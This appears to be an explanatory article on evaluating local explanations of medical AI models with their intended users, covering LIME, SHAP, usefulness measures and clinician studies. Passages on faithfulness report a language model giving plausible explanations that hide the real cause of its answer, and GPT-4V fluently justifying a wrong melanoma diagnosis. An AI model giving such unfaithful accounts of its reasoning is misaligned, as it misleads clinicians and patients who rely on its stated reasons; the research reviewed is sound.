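# Evaluating local explanations of a model with their intended users: clinician studies, their cost and the alternatives

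## What is a local explanation, and what are the ways to evaluate one?

A local explanation is an account of why a machine learning model gave its output for one case. Hospitals, banks and courts use models to predict, for example, the chance that a patient has a disease or that a borrower will default. Many of these models combine their inputs in ways too complicated for a person to follow, so researchers have built methods to explain their predictions. This field, called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning, has many such methods but no agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

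A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all cases, while a local explanation covers a single case. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the examples of a scientist who needs a global explanation to learn which features govern the formation of galaxies, and a loan applicant who needs a local one to learn why the bank said no. Medical papers sometimes give both. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis*, a study of intensive care patients, ranks the ratio of two blood proteins, CRP and albumin, as the strongest influence on predicted deaths over the whole group. For one patient with a predicted chance of dying of 0.84, it attributes 0.31 of that to the patient's own ratio. The review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* found that most explanation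 work on such models stops at global rankings.

### The main forms

An invented patient, a woman of 68, arrives at an emergency department with a fever and a cough. Her doctor suspects a serious infection and uses a model to estimate her risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. The model returns 62%. Real tools work similarly. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2024, takes up to 22 measurements and returns a risk along with the data that most influenced it (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026, *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*).

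The doctor might first see a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the 62%. The two best-known methods for computing those numbers are LIME and SHAP.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the model's internals. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the case, each with some parts switched off, and records the model's output for each. Copies closer to the original case get more weight. LIME then fits a short linear formula to the weighted results, balancing a close match to the model's outputs against using few inputs. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's opening illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. The formula only has to match the model for cases similar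 to this patient's, and may match it badly for other patients.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the inputs are the players and the prediction is the payout. SHAP starts from a baseline, the model's average prediction without any information about the patient. It then adds the inputs one at a time and measures how much each one changes the expected prediction. These changes can depend on the order in which inputs are added, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

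In an example from Lundberg and Lee, the order in which symptoms are added changes how much each one contributes to a sickness score. The score is 0 for a patient with neither fever nor cough, 5 for a patient with only one of the two symptoms, and 2 for a patient with both. For a patient with both, the calculation starts from 0. If fever is added first, it raises the score by 5, and cough then lowers it by 3. If cough is added first, the two amounts are swapped. Averaged over both orders, each symptom contributes (5 − 3) / 2 = 1, and the two contributions add up to the score of 2.

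For the woman in the emergency department, suppose the baseline is 0.35, roughly the rate of sepsis among the 6,027 patients whom Watson and colleagues studied. The explanation might then read:

0.35 (baseline) + 0.14 (high lactate) + 0.10 (high procalcitonin) + 0.09 (fast breathing) − 0.04 (normal blood pressure) − 0.02 (everything else) = 0.62

SHAP gives each input a number, and these numbers always add up to the difference between the model's prediction for a case and its average prediction. LIME's coefficients need not. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values add up this way and also meet two further conditions: an absent input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes to give that input a larger effect.

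The proof still leaves a lot to the analyst. The numbers depend on which patients supply the baseline and on how the software fills in the inputs it treats as unknown. A common shortcut assumes the inputs are independent, although temperature and heart rate are not. With 22 inputs there are more than four million subsets to compare, so for many models the software estimates the values from a sample. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* warns against reading SHAP values causally. Here, the +0.14 means that her lactate raised the model's output, but it doesn't show what is making her ill.

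If the hospital also ran a model on her chest X-ray, the doctor might get a saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the output. LIME can make one by greying out patches of the image instead of switching off measurements. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that they had deliberately trained badly to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. LIME highlighted the snow. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations and 3 did afterwards.

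A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. For this patient, it could be that the model would have given 44%, below the 50% at which the hospital acts, if her lactate had been normal. Another kind of local explanation shows the doctor similar past cases, perhaps the five earlier patients whose measurements most resemble hers, four of whom turned out to have sepsis. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for language-processing models, lists a similar kind that shows the user the training examples that most influenced the prediction.

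Last, the doctor might read a natural language explanation, such as "Her raised lactate and rapid breathing suggest that the infection is already affecting her organs." A language model can write such an explanation of its own output, or a separate program can write one for another model's output. This is the easiest of these forms to understand. Madsen and colleagues argue that more abstract forms are usually easier to understand but may be less faithful to what the model does.

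### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

That trade-off involves two qualities that researchers often conflate, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. Usefulness is a third quality, which is how much the explanation improves its user's performance on the task compared with the same advice without an explanation. If emergency doctors make the right call on 70 patients in 100 when they see only the risk, and on 74 when they also see the attribution, the attribution leads to four more correct decisions per 100 patients. If they stay at 70, the attribution isn't useful in this sense, even if the doctors like it.

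Language models provide the clearest examples of explanations that are plausible but not faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) reproduces one from an experiment by Turpin and colleagues. A language model was asked whether a sentence about the footballer David Silva taking a throw-in was plausible. It chose option B, "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are a common part of football. When the two options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders do not usually take throw-ins. Either explanation might satisfy a reader who saw only one of them, but neither mentions the order of the options, which was the only thing that had changed. The sentence about the woman's lactate could be unfaithful in the same way, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that a doctor who accepts such an explanation unchecked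 may choose the wrong treatment.

An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues recall a dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A faithful attribution for a model trained on that data would rank the identification number near the top. No doctor would accept it as a medical reason, but it would be one of the most useful entries for a developer checking the model.

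An explanation can be useful without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an imaginary system. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and they do better at their task. The highlights still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better user performance is no evidence of faithfulness. They also rule out human ratings as a test of it, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. The remaining tests are indirect and can give conflicting results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the matter as an open problem.

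Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) take the view in *From Plausible to Actionable* that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This conflicts less than it seems to with the usefulness of the rigged highlights, which only help users decide whether to accept the output. A user who mistook the highlighted words for the model's reasons and corrected them in the record would be acting on noise. So an explanation may be useful for one task and harmful for another, even with the same user.

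In medicine, the most important mistake to avoid is confusing plausibility with usefulness, because clinicians' approval is much easier to measure than their performance. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular staff, one clinician approved of a SHAP chart because it gave most weight to NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, as the clinician would have guessed. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, showed 30 doctors, nurses and other clinicians a sepsis tool's display with and without SHAP values. The clinicians read the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, and all 30 preferred the display that included them. This is good evidence that clinicians can understand such a chart and want it. However, the main outcomes were correct reading and self-reported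 understanding, so the study does not show whether the chart would help clinicians treat patients better. Agreement with a doctor's expectations is also weak evidence that an explanation is good, because the doctor may be wrong.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of testing an explanation into three levels, according to who takes part and what they do. Later writers, including Madsen and colleagues, have adopted these terms.

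Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. If researchers build a system to help doctors diagnose a certain disease, they test it with doctors diagnosing that disease. Doshi-Velez and Kim also give the example of a homework-hint program, which researchers would test by checking whether students score better. Researchers can use the exact task or a shorter or partial version, which makes it easier to find experts willing to take part. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a demanding comparison with how much explanations written by people help others do the same task. For the sepsis model, an application-grounded test might have emergency doctors decide whether to start antibiotics, with and without the attribution. Doshi-Velez and Kim want this level of evaluation whenever the researcher has a concrete application in mind.

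Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simpler task. The participants can be lay people, who are cheaper and far more numerous than specialists. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say what must change to alter the output. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level suitable for general questions about explanations, such as which kinds people understand best when they have very little time. They also find it attractive when the intended users are hard to reach, provided the simple task keeps the essence of the real one.

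Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure as a proxy for quality, such as the number of inputs in an explanation or the depth of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the type of model or measure. They say it may also suit methods that are not yet mature and cases where experiments on people would be unethical. They do not list expense among these conditions, though they acknowledge that the approach attracts researchers because even a simple human study takes time, money and an ethics board's approval. For cases where specialists are hard to recruit, Doshi-Velez and Kim describe falling back on an easier experiment with other people.

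They say the level of evaluation should match the claim. A paper that claims to help with a particular application should include a test in that application, or at least a human experiment on a closely related task. A paper that claims only to produce shorter explanations can measure their length. By this standard, the founding papers on feature attribution support less than their medical examples suggest. Ribeiro and colleagues open with a doctor and a flu patient, but they ran their experiments with online crowd workers and graduate students. The crowd workers picked the better of two programs for sorting texts about religion and marked words that such a program should ignore. The graduate students looked at images of huskies. Lundberg and Lee had crowd workers divide the credit for the fever-and-cough score, and found that their answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the competing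 methods. This human-grounded result is about how well SHAP matches human intuition about a very simple model.

Cheaper tests would be enough if they reliably predicted the results of the expensive ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed this as an open problem, since nobody knew which formal measures suited which real tasks, or which features a simplified task had to keep. They proposed a large table of explanation methods against real tasks, with measured performance in every cell, from which researchers could learn what carries over from one task to another. They acknowledged that the table would be expensive to fill, since each cell needs an experiment in a real application.

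Doshi-Velez and Kim call a test on the real task the best way to show that a system works. Many researchers go further and hold that the usefulness of a local explanation can only be judged by studying its intended users. This standard is hard to meet in medicine, where such studies are rare. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of kidney disease models, found none that had fully validated its SHAP or LIME explanations with clinicians. The argument for the stricter view defines usefulness as a change in somebody's performance, which can't be measured by examining an attribution chart or a heatmap alone. That definition does not settle whether other evidence could ever substitute for measuring performance.

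## Why does the usefulness of an explanation depend on who uses it?

Usefulness is a difference between two averages. For a group of users g, a task t and an explanation e:

U(g, t, e) = E[performance of g on t with the advice and e] − E[performance of g on t with the same advice alone]

E is the expected value, here the average over the people in the group and the cases they would meet. Performance is measured in whatever way suits the task, such as the share of correct decisions or the time each one takes. The explanation helps this group with this task if U is positive, but if U is negative, the group would do better with the advice alone.

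The second term matters because advice usually changes decisions whether or not anyone explains it. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which eight clinicians judged ten synthetic patient records for heart attack risk. They gave their own answer first, then saw a model's prediction, its confidence and a LIME chart. They switched to the model's answer in five of the six cases where they had disagreed with it, and their accuracy rose overall. No clinician saw the prediction without the chart, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the explanation. The chart may even have made them less accurate than they would have been without it.

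An invented example shows how U can differ between groups. Suppose the hospital from the sepsis example gives its model's advice to experienced emergency doctors and to newly qualified ones. Each group sees 100 patients, and the model is right about 80 of them. Each cell in the table gives the number of correct decisions.

| | Model right (80 patients) | Model wrong (20 patients) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
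| Experienced doctors, advice alone | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Experienced doctors, advice and attribution | 72 | 13 | 85 |
| New doctors, advice alone | 68 | 8 | 76 |
| New doctors, advice and attribution | 70 | 3 | 73 |

The experienced doctors use the attribution to catch the model's mistakes. For instance, they see that a high score rests mostly on lactate, and they know the patient has just had a seizure, which also raises lactate. The new doctors see a list of plausible medical reasons and follow the model more often, including when it is wrong. U is +5 for the experienced doctors and −3 for the new ones, although the attributions are identical. A study that recruited equal numbers of both and reported only the average would give +1, which is wrong for both groups. Members of a single profession can also differ, as ten sonographers did when they worked with advice that came with explanations,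 so even one group's U is an average.

The sign of U can also change with the quality of the model's advice. The attribution raises the new doctors' accuracy by 2.5 percentage points when the model is right and lowers it by 25 points when the model is wrong. If the model were right about 95 patients in 100 and the doctors responded to it in the same way, the attribution would add about one correct decision per 100 patients (95 × 0.025 − 5 × 0.25 ≈ 1.1). The doctors would be no better at spotting errors, but they would see fewer of them.

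An explanation therefore has no single usefulness score that holds for all users, although its faithfulness to the model is the same whoever reads it. Researchers may still not need a new experiment for every new group. If one explanation were more useful than another for nearly everybody, they could compare the two with whichever users were available. Whether that happens is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what makes users differ.

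### Knowledge, time, purpose and responsibility

For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half were senior and half were residents. During interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, the intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The emergency clinicians imagined a model that ranks arriving patients by urgency and places a patient who looks well near the top.

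Almost everything the clinicians wanted depended on what they already knew. They asked to see which features lay behind a prediction so that they could compare these with their own view of the patient, especially when they disagreed with the prediction. A user without a view of the patient can't make that comparison. Knowledge can also make an explanation redundant. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that telling intensive care staff why a patient is on the ward is of little use, because they already know. Naming age as an important feature doesn't help either if the staff would treat a patient of any age the same way. A doctor arriving from another ward might want to know both why the patient is there and that age affected the prediction.

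The same person may find an explanation useful or not depending on how much time they have. The clinicians thought that similar past patients could help with a difficult diagnosis, when a doctor has time to compare cases. They did not want them in intensive care or the emergency department, where, emergency clinicians said, "there are a thousand things going on at once". Alattal and colleagues heard the same objection to a simpler display, LIME charts, in four workshops they ran for the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, with data scientists, clinicians and regulators. The data scientists found the charts easy to read, but the clinicians said they would need considerable time to work out how a combination of bars made a patient high-risk, and that they would not have that time. An explanation that improves decisions when users study it for two minutes may have a U of zero or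 less when they have only ten seconds.

People also use explanations for different purposes. Emergency clinicians wanted help deciding which patient to see next, so a short list of features was enough to direct their attention. Intensive care clinicians, who watch the same patient for hours or days, wanted to see what change in the patient's condition had set off the alarm. One junior emergency doctor wanted to tell the developers what might be causing false alarms. An explanation of one patient's score would help little with that, because it requires knowing how the model works in general.

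The contrast is sharper between clinicians and regulators. In the MHRA workshops, the group looked at three models of heart attack risk. Age was the most influential feature in one model and a history of angina in the other two. Weight came third in one model but was missing from the top five in the others. The regulators found these global rankings valuable because they help in choosing between models and in checking a model against medical knowledge before use. They showed little interest in why a model classified a particular patient as it did. The clinicians wanted local explanations and were content with a short briefing on the model as a whole. In terms of the formula, the two groups have different tasks. A regulator performs well by approving safe models and stopping unsafe ones, and a chart about one patient helps very little with that.

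Lastly, users differ in whether they must answer for the decision. The clinicians in Toronto saw explainability chiefly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. If a model departed from the hospital's protocol and nobody knew why, one senior emergency doctor said, "we are going to be nervous". A doctor in that position might value an explanation even if it never changes a diagnosis. If performance means diagnostic accuracy, U is then zero, and the calculation leaves out the doctor's reason for wanting the explanation. It seems right to treat justifying a decision as part of a doctor's job and include it in the measure of performance, but the justification has to be true. A doctor who passes on an unfaithful explanation gives the patient a false reason, even if it sounds reassuring.

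Regulators are responsible for the safety of a device across all the patients it will affect. In the pilot, the model made several errors, including classifying a high-risk patient as low-risk, which the clinicians accepted. The regulators took this as a sign of over-reliance, while the clinicians said the explanations had made them more confident in their diagnoses.

Interviews and workshops like these show which differences might matter, but not how much. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose clinicians who already knew something about machine learning and asked them about tools they had never used, and people can be wrong about what will help them. Still, several of these wants conflict, and no single display could satisfy both an intensive care doctor who has only seconds to read it and a regulator comparing three models.

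### Can developers guess what doctors need?

The cheapest alternative to studying users is to rely on the developer's own judgement. Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) tested this in *What is Interpretable?* by asking computer scientists to predict doctors' reactions. The researchers trained a neural network on the records of 30,389 heart failure patients to estimate the risk of death within a year. They built a website that presented different kinds of evidence about the network, including its accuracy, its training data, simple approximations of it, and an interactive tool for changing a patient's features and seeing how the predicted risk changed.

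Fourteen doctors rated their confidence in the network from 1 to 5 after seeing different sequences of this evidence. Thirty computer scientists with a background in machine learning saw the same material and guessed how confident an average doctor would be. An algorithm chose which sequence to show next, favouring those that had scored well or that few people had rated.

The computer scientists expected doctors to be most confident after seeing everything except the network's methodology, but the doctors gave higher ratings to four other sequences. The longest sequence of general evidence also produced less confidence than some shorter ones. For individual patients, the interactive tool raised the doctors' confidence a good deal, while learning whether the patient had survived raised it only a little. The computer scientists had predicted the opposite, probably because developers judge a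 model by whether its predictions come true. But one patient's survival is very weak evidence of whether a predicted risk of, say, 20% was accurate, and the doctors may have seen this more clearly than the computer scientists did.

Lahav and colleagues studied fourteen doctors, too few to establish their conclusion that designers cannot predict what will build a user's trust. They acknowledge that statistically significant results would need more participants. Some of the doctors may not have been intended users, since the partial list of contributors includes specialists in neonatal medicine and immunology, who rarely manage heart failure in adults. The experiment also measured confidence in the network, which can rise without decisions improving. Still, it provides a specific case in which developers ranked two kinds of evidence the wrong way round for their audience. Together with the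 LIME charts that only the data scientists found simple, this case is a reason to distrust a developer's claim that an explanation is obviously clear.

### The public and medical students on cancer risk

Most researchers who can't recruit clinicians use substitutes, usually students or paid online volunteers, and lately also language models. This is called human-grounded evaluation, and it works if the substitutes lead to the same conclusions as the intended users would. Few experiments have tested this by giving both groups the same explanations.

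*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of explaining predictions from QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer and that researchers have tested with British general practitioners (GPs). The two were SHAP and a simpler feature attribution called Occlusion-1, which resets one feature at a time to the value for a healthy 40-year-old, keeping the others unchanged, and records how much the prediction changes. One fictitious patient is a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer estimates her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%. Without the difficulty swallowing it would be 1.1%, so Occlusion-1 attributes 30.8 percentage points to that symptom. It attributes 28.7 points to her age and 22.1 to her indigestion.

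Each of these numbers has a plain meaning, but they don't divide up the risk as SHAP values do. The six that the researchers displayed add up to more than 108 points because the features reinforce one another in the model, so removing any one of them takes away most of the risk.

Ninety-four members of the public and 69 medical students each read four cases. For two cases, everyone saw SHAP as a chart. For the other two, half of each group saw Occlusion-1 as a chart and half saw it as a list of sentences. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it. They also had to choose the correct description of what the percentages meant from four options.

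Several conclusions were the same in both groups. On average, Occlusion-1 scored higher than SHAP for understanding (by 0.45 points with the public and 0.58 with the students) and for trust (by 0.44 and 0.38). Both groups felt they understood the sentences better than the SHAP chart. Neither group recognised the correct description of one method reliably more often than that of the other, and most results were close to guessing. The best result was the students' on Occlusion-1, roughly 39% correct compared with 25% for guessing. People in both groups could usually name the most important feature in a chart but could not say what its number meant.

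The samples were too small to tell whether the public and the students differed in which format they trusted. Compared with the SHAP chart, the public trusted the Occlusion-1 sentences significantly more, and the students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart significantly more. Rago and colleagues describe this as a contradiction between the two studies, but it may not be one, because a result that is significant in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. The advantage of the Occlusion-1 chart was 0.39 points with the public and 0.57 with the students, and that of the sentences was 0.46 and 0.23. The margins of error on these figures overlap almost entirely.

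The experiment doesn't show whether GPs would agree with either group. Rago and colleagues started from an earlier study in which a simple attribution chart did not make GPs trust QCancer more or follow it more often, and they suspected that the GPs had found the chart hard to understand. Medical students with an average age of 22 have not spent years deciding whom to refer, though they may read a chart much as GPs do. Nobody in the experiment made a referral decision, so it did not measure U for anyone. It does suggest that participants who are cheap to recruit can reveal a badly confusing explanation. If students and the public both don't understand what a percentage means, a developer has good reason to rewrite the display before testing it with GPs.

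### Lay people, students and physicians on skin disease

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured diagnoses and gave some participants the advice alone, so their results fit the formula directly. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. The first showed only a model's diagnosis and its confidence. The other three added, respectively, a saliency map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, and a natural language explanation. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that played no part in the diagnosis, wrote the natural language explanations. The researchers gave it the first model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it for reasons.

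In the first experiment, 623 lay people decided whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The model was right about exactly 10 of the 12. In the second, 153 primary care physicians, with six years of experience on average, typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of a wide range of skin diseases. The model was right about 9.5 of the 12 on average. Without help, the lay people were right 69.7% of the time. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, since they were choosing among hundreds of diseases from a photograph alone.

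The table gives the gain in accuracy over unaided work, in percentage points. For physicians it counts the first diagnosis only.

| Display | Lay people | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| Advice and saliency map | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| Advice and similar images | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| Advice and natural language explanation | +7.7 | +17.7 |

Subtracting the first row gives U. For the natural language explanation, U is +2.9 points for lay people and −8.1 for physicians. The order of the four displays is exactly reversed between the groups, and physicians did worse with every explanation than with none. This pattern matches the invented hospital, but chance could have produced it. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the margin of error for physicians runs from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 4.

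The result is firmer when the lay people's cases are split by whether the model was right. When it was right, the advice alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 points, and the advice with a natural language explanation raised it by 13.4. When it was wrong, the advice alone lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points, and the explained advice lowered it by 21.1. The explanation therefore raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the model was wrong, and this widening of the gap was statistically significant. Weighted by the 10 correct and 2 incorrect predictions, the two effects average to the overall gain of 2.9 points. If people reacted the same way to a worse model, the explanation would lower their overall accuracy once the model was right less than about 58% of the time.

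Lay people, then, gained from the explanation because it made them more likely to follow a model that was usually right. In one case, the model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V supplied a standard warning sign: "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues say that the explanation wrongly matched the mole's abnormal features to the criteria for melanoma, and that such explanations seem plausible to people without medical training but mislead them. The language model's advantage over saliency maps and similar images was clearest among the explanations that three dermatologists had rated as poor.

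The physicians performed almost as well when the model was wrong, whichever display they had. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' training. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's summary that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". On this account, physicians check the explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

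The mechanism is plausible, but the numbers only partly support the slogan. On average the explanation helped the beginners more than the experts, so the slogan can apply only to cases where the model is wrong. In those cases the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time unaided, so their accuracy could not fall much even if they followed every wrong answer. The two groups also had different tasks, models and explanation wording, and Xu and colleagues say the two experiments are not directly comparable.

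For that reason, the researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students followed the model more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers classed participants as "deferential" if they gave no correct answers in the cases where the model was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students, a narrowly statistically significant difference.

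This is the cleanest comparison of a substitute with an intended user among these experiments, but its measure of deference also depends on how difficult the cases are. Each participant saw only two or three cases in which the model was wrong. At 11.5% accuracy, a physician who ignored the model completely would still get all of them wrong about three times in four, and would then count as deferential. Someone who knows more dermatology would be labelled deferential less often without being any more independent. The same problem affects the paper's finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice. A better measure would count how often people abandon a correct answer for the model's wrong one, though they would have few correct answers to abandon on cases this difficult.

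### What a substitute can tell

In the QCancer study, medical students had similar preferences to the public and similar failures of understanding. In dermatology, accurate advice helped both lay people and physicians with every display. When the model was wrong, a fluent explanation did extra harm to lay people but not to physicians. The ranking of the displays also differed between the two groups, though that ranking may mean little. The lay substitutes agreed with the better-trained group on whether people like a display and can follow it, but they were a poor guide to how much an explanation adds to advice, which is what U measures.

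If less expert people generally rely more on a model, a study with students could still serve as a one-sided test, because an explanation that doesn't lead students into errors would be unlikely to mislead physicians. If an explanation did mislead students, physicians might still see through it. The study also wouldn't show whether an explanation helps physicians, because a student may learn from it that an irregular border is suspicious, which a physician already knows.

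It is uncertain how far to trust even the one-sided test. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers in other fields of medicine have found that wrong advice misleads experts too. Half of their own physicians saw the model's advice before giving any answer, and among those who had the natural language explanation, this order raised the deferential share by 19 points. Expertise seems to protect people best when they have already committed to an opinion, which they may not have time to do in a busy clinic.

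Users also differ in more than knowledge. A student at a computer has no queue of patients and will never have to defend the diagnosis to a family. The same was true of the physicians in this experiment, who judged photographs online without a medical history or an examination. Recruiting from the right profession brings in the right knowledge, but researchers have to design the study to recreate the time pressure, purpose and responsibility of clinical work.

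## What should a user study measure?

The formula for U doesn't specify what counts as performance, and researchers choose very different measures. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 82 studies and coded every property each one measured, whatever name the study gave it. The table shows some of the properties they counted.

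| Property | Meaning in the review | Studies (of 82) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | User correctly interprets the output, the explanation or the model | 33 |
| Trust | User's confidence in the system's competence | about 30 |
| Usefulness | Explanation helps the user reach a goal | about 25 |
| Performance | How well the user does the task with the system | 23 |
| Confidence | User's belief that a decision is correct | 22 |
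| Efficiency | Speed at the task | 12 |
| Satisfaction | User's sense of fulfilment | 11 |
| Reliance | User's willingness to give the machine control | 2 |

Most of these numbers come from asking people what they think. Only one study measured usefulness through behaviour, while the rest used questions or interviews. To measure understanding, 17 studies relied only on users' own reports, and only two used a questionnaire to test what users believed about how the model worked. Most research teams also wrote their own questions, so trust scores from different studies may not mean the same thing.

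The figure for reliance is low partly because of how Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define it. About ten studies recorded whether users changed their answer or agreed with the system, which is closer to what most researchers mean by reliance. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues count these under a different property, the power of an explanation to make users accept a prediction.

### Preference and trust

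Clinicians may ignore a display they dislike, so it is worth asking which one they prefer, although approval is no substitute for performance.

Another problem with measuring trust is that more of it isn't always better. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten studies with clinicians. Explanations raised trust in five, had no significant effect in three, and could raise or lower it in the other two. Whether any of these results is good depends on whether the model deserved the trust. Clinicians may also overrule a model they trust or follow one they don't trust much. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) conclude that trust scores do not show whether people rely on advice appropriately.

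### Predicting the model's output

A more objective test is to show people a case with its explanation and ask them to predict the model's answer. This measures whether they understand the model, and it works even when nobody knows the correct diagnosis. However, a doctor using a real tool can already see the model's answer and has to decide whether to believe it.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two tasks using 24 photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 online workers saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 workers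 judged the plates themselves, 65 of them with the AI's advice and an explanation, 19 with the advice alone and 18 with no advice.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Judging the plates** | | |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
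| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The explanation that people preferred and trusted more in one task was the one they preferred and trusted less in the other. The prediction scores also did not indicate that people would catch far more of the AI's mistakes when shown similar plates than when shown the ingredient list. The people judging the plates still preferred the ingredient list.

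Buçinca and colleagues suspect the cause is mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when judging a plate they can skip it and accept the advice. When the researchers asked 11 further participants to judge plates while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction task. Talking through each decision may have made them pay more attention. If so, thinking aloud, a standard way to study how people use software, changes the behaviour it is meant to reveal. But these participants were mostly graduate students, who may have differed from the online workers for other reasons.

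People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than those who saw its advice alone (3.56 against 3.17), and they were also more accurate (74% against 68%). So the ratings were right about whether to explain the advice but wrong about which explanation would help people catch more errors, which is what developers choosing between two displays need to know.

### Influence on decisions

The simplest behavioural measure of whether advice changed a decision is the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people change their answer after seeing the advice. In the physical simulation reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%).

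For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the emergency doctor first puts the woman's risk of sepsis at 30%, sees the model's 62% and settles on 46%. The weight of advice is (46 − 30) / (62 − 30) = 0.5, so the doctor moved halfway to the model's estimate. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice and 1 means she adopted it. If she had lowered her estimate to 22%, the value would be −0.25.

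A user study must record doctors' initial estimates, before they see the model's prediction, because a final answer close to the model's can have different causes, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out. A doctor who estimated 60% from the start and stayed there ends up near the model's 62% without having been influenced by it.

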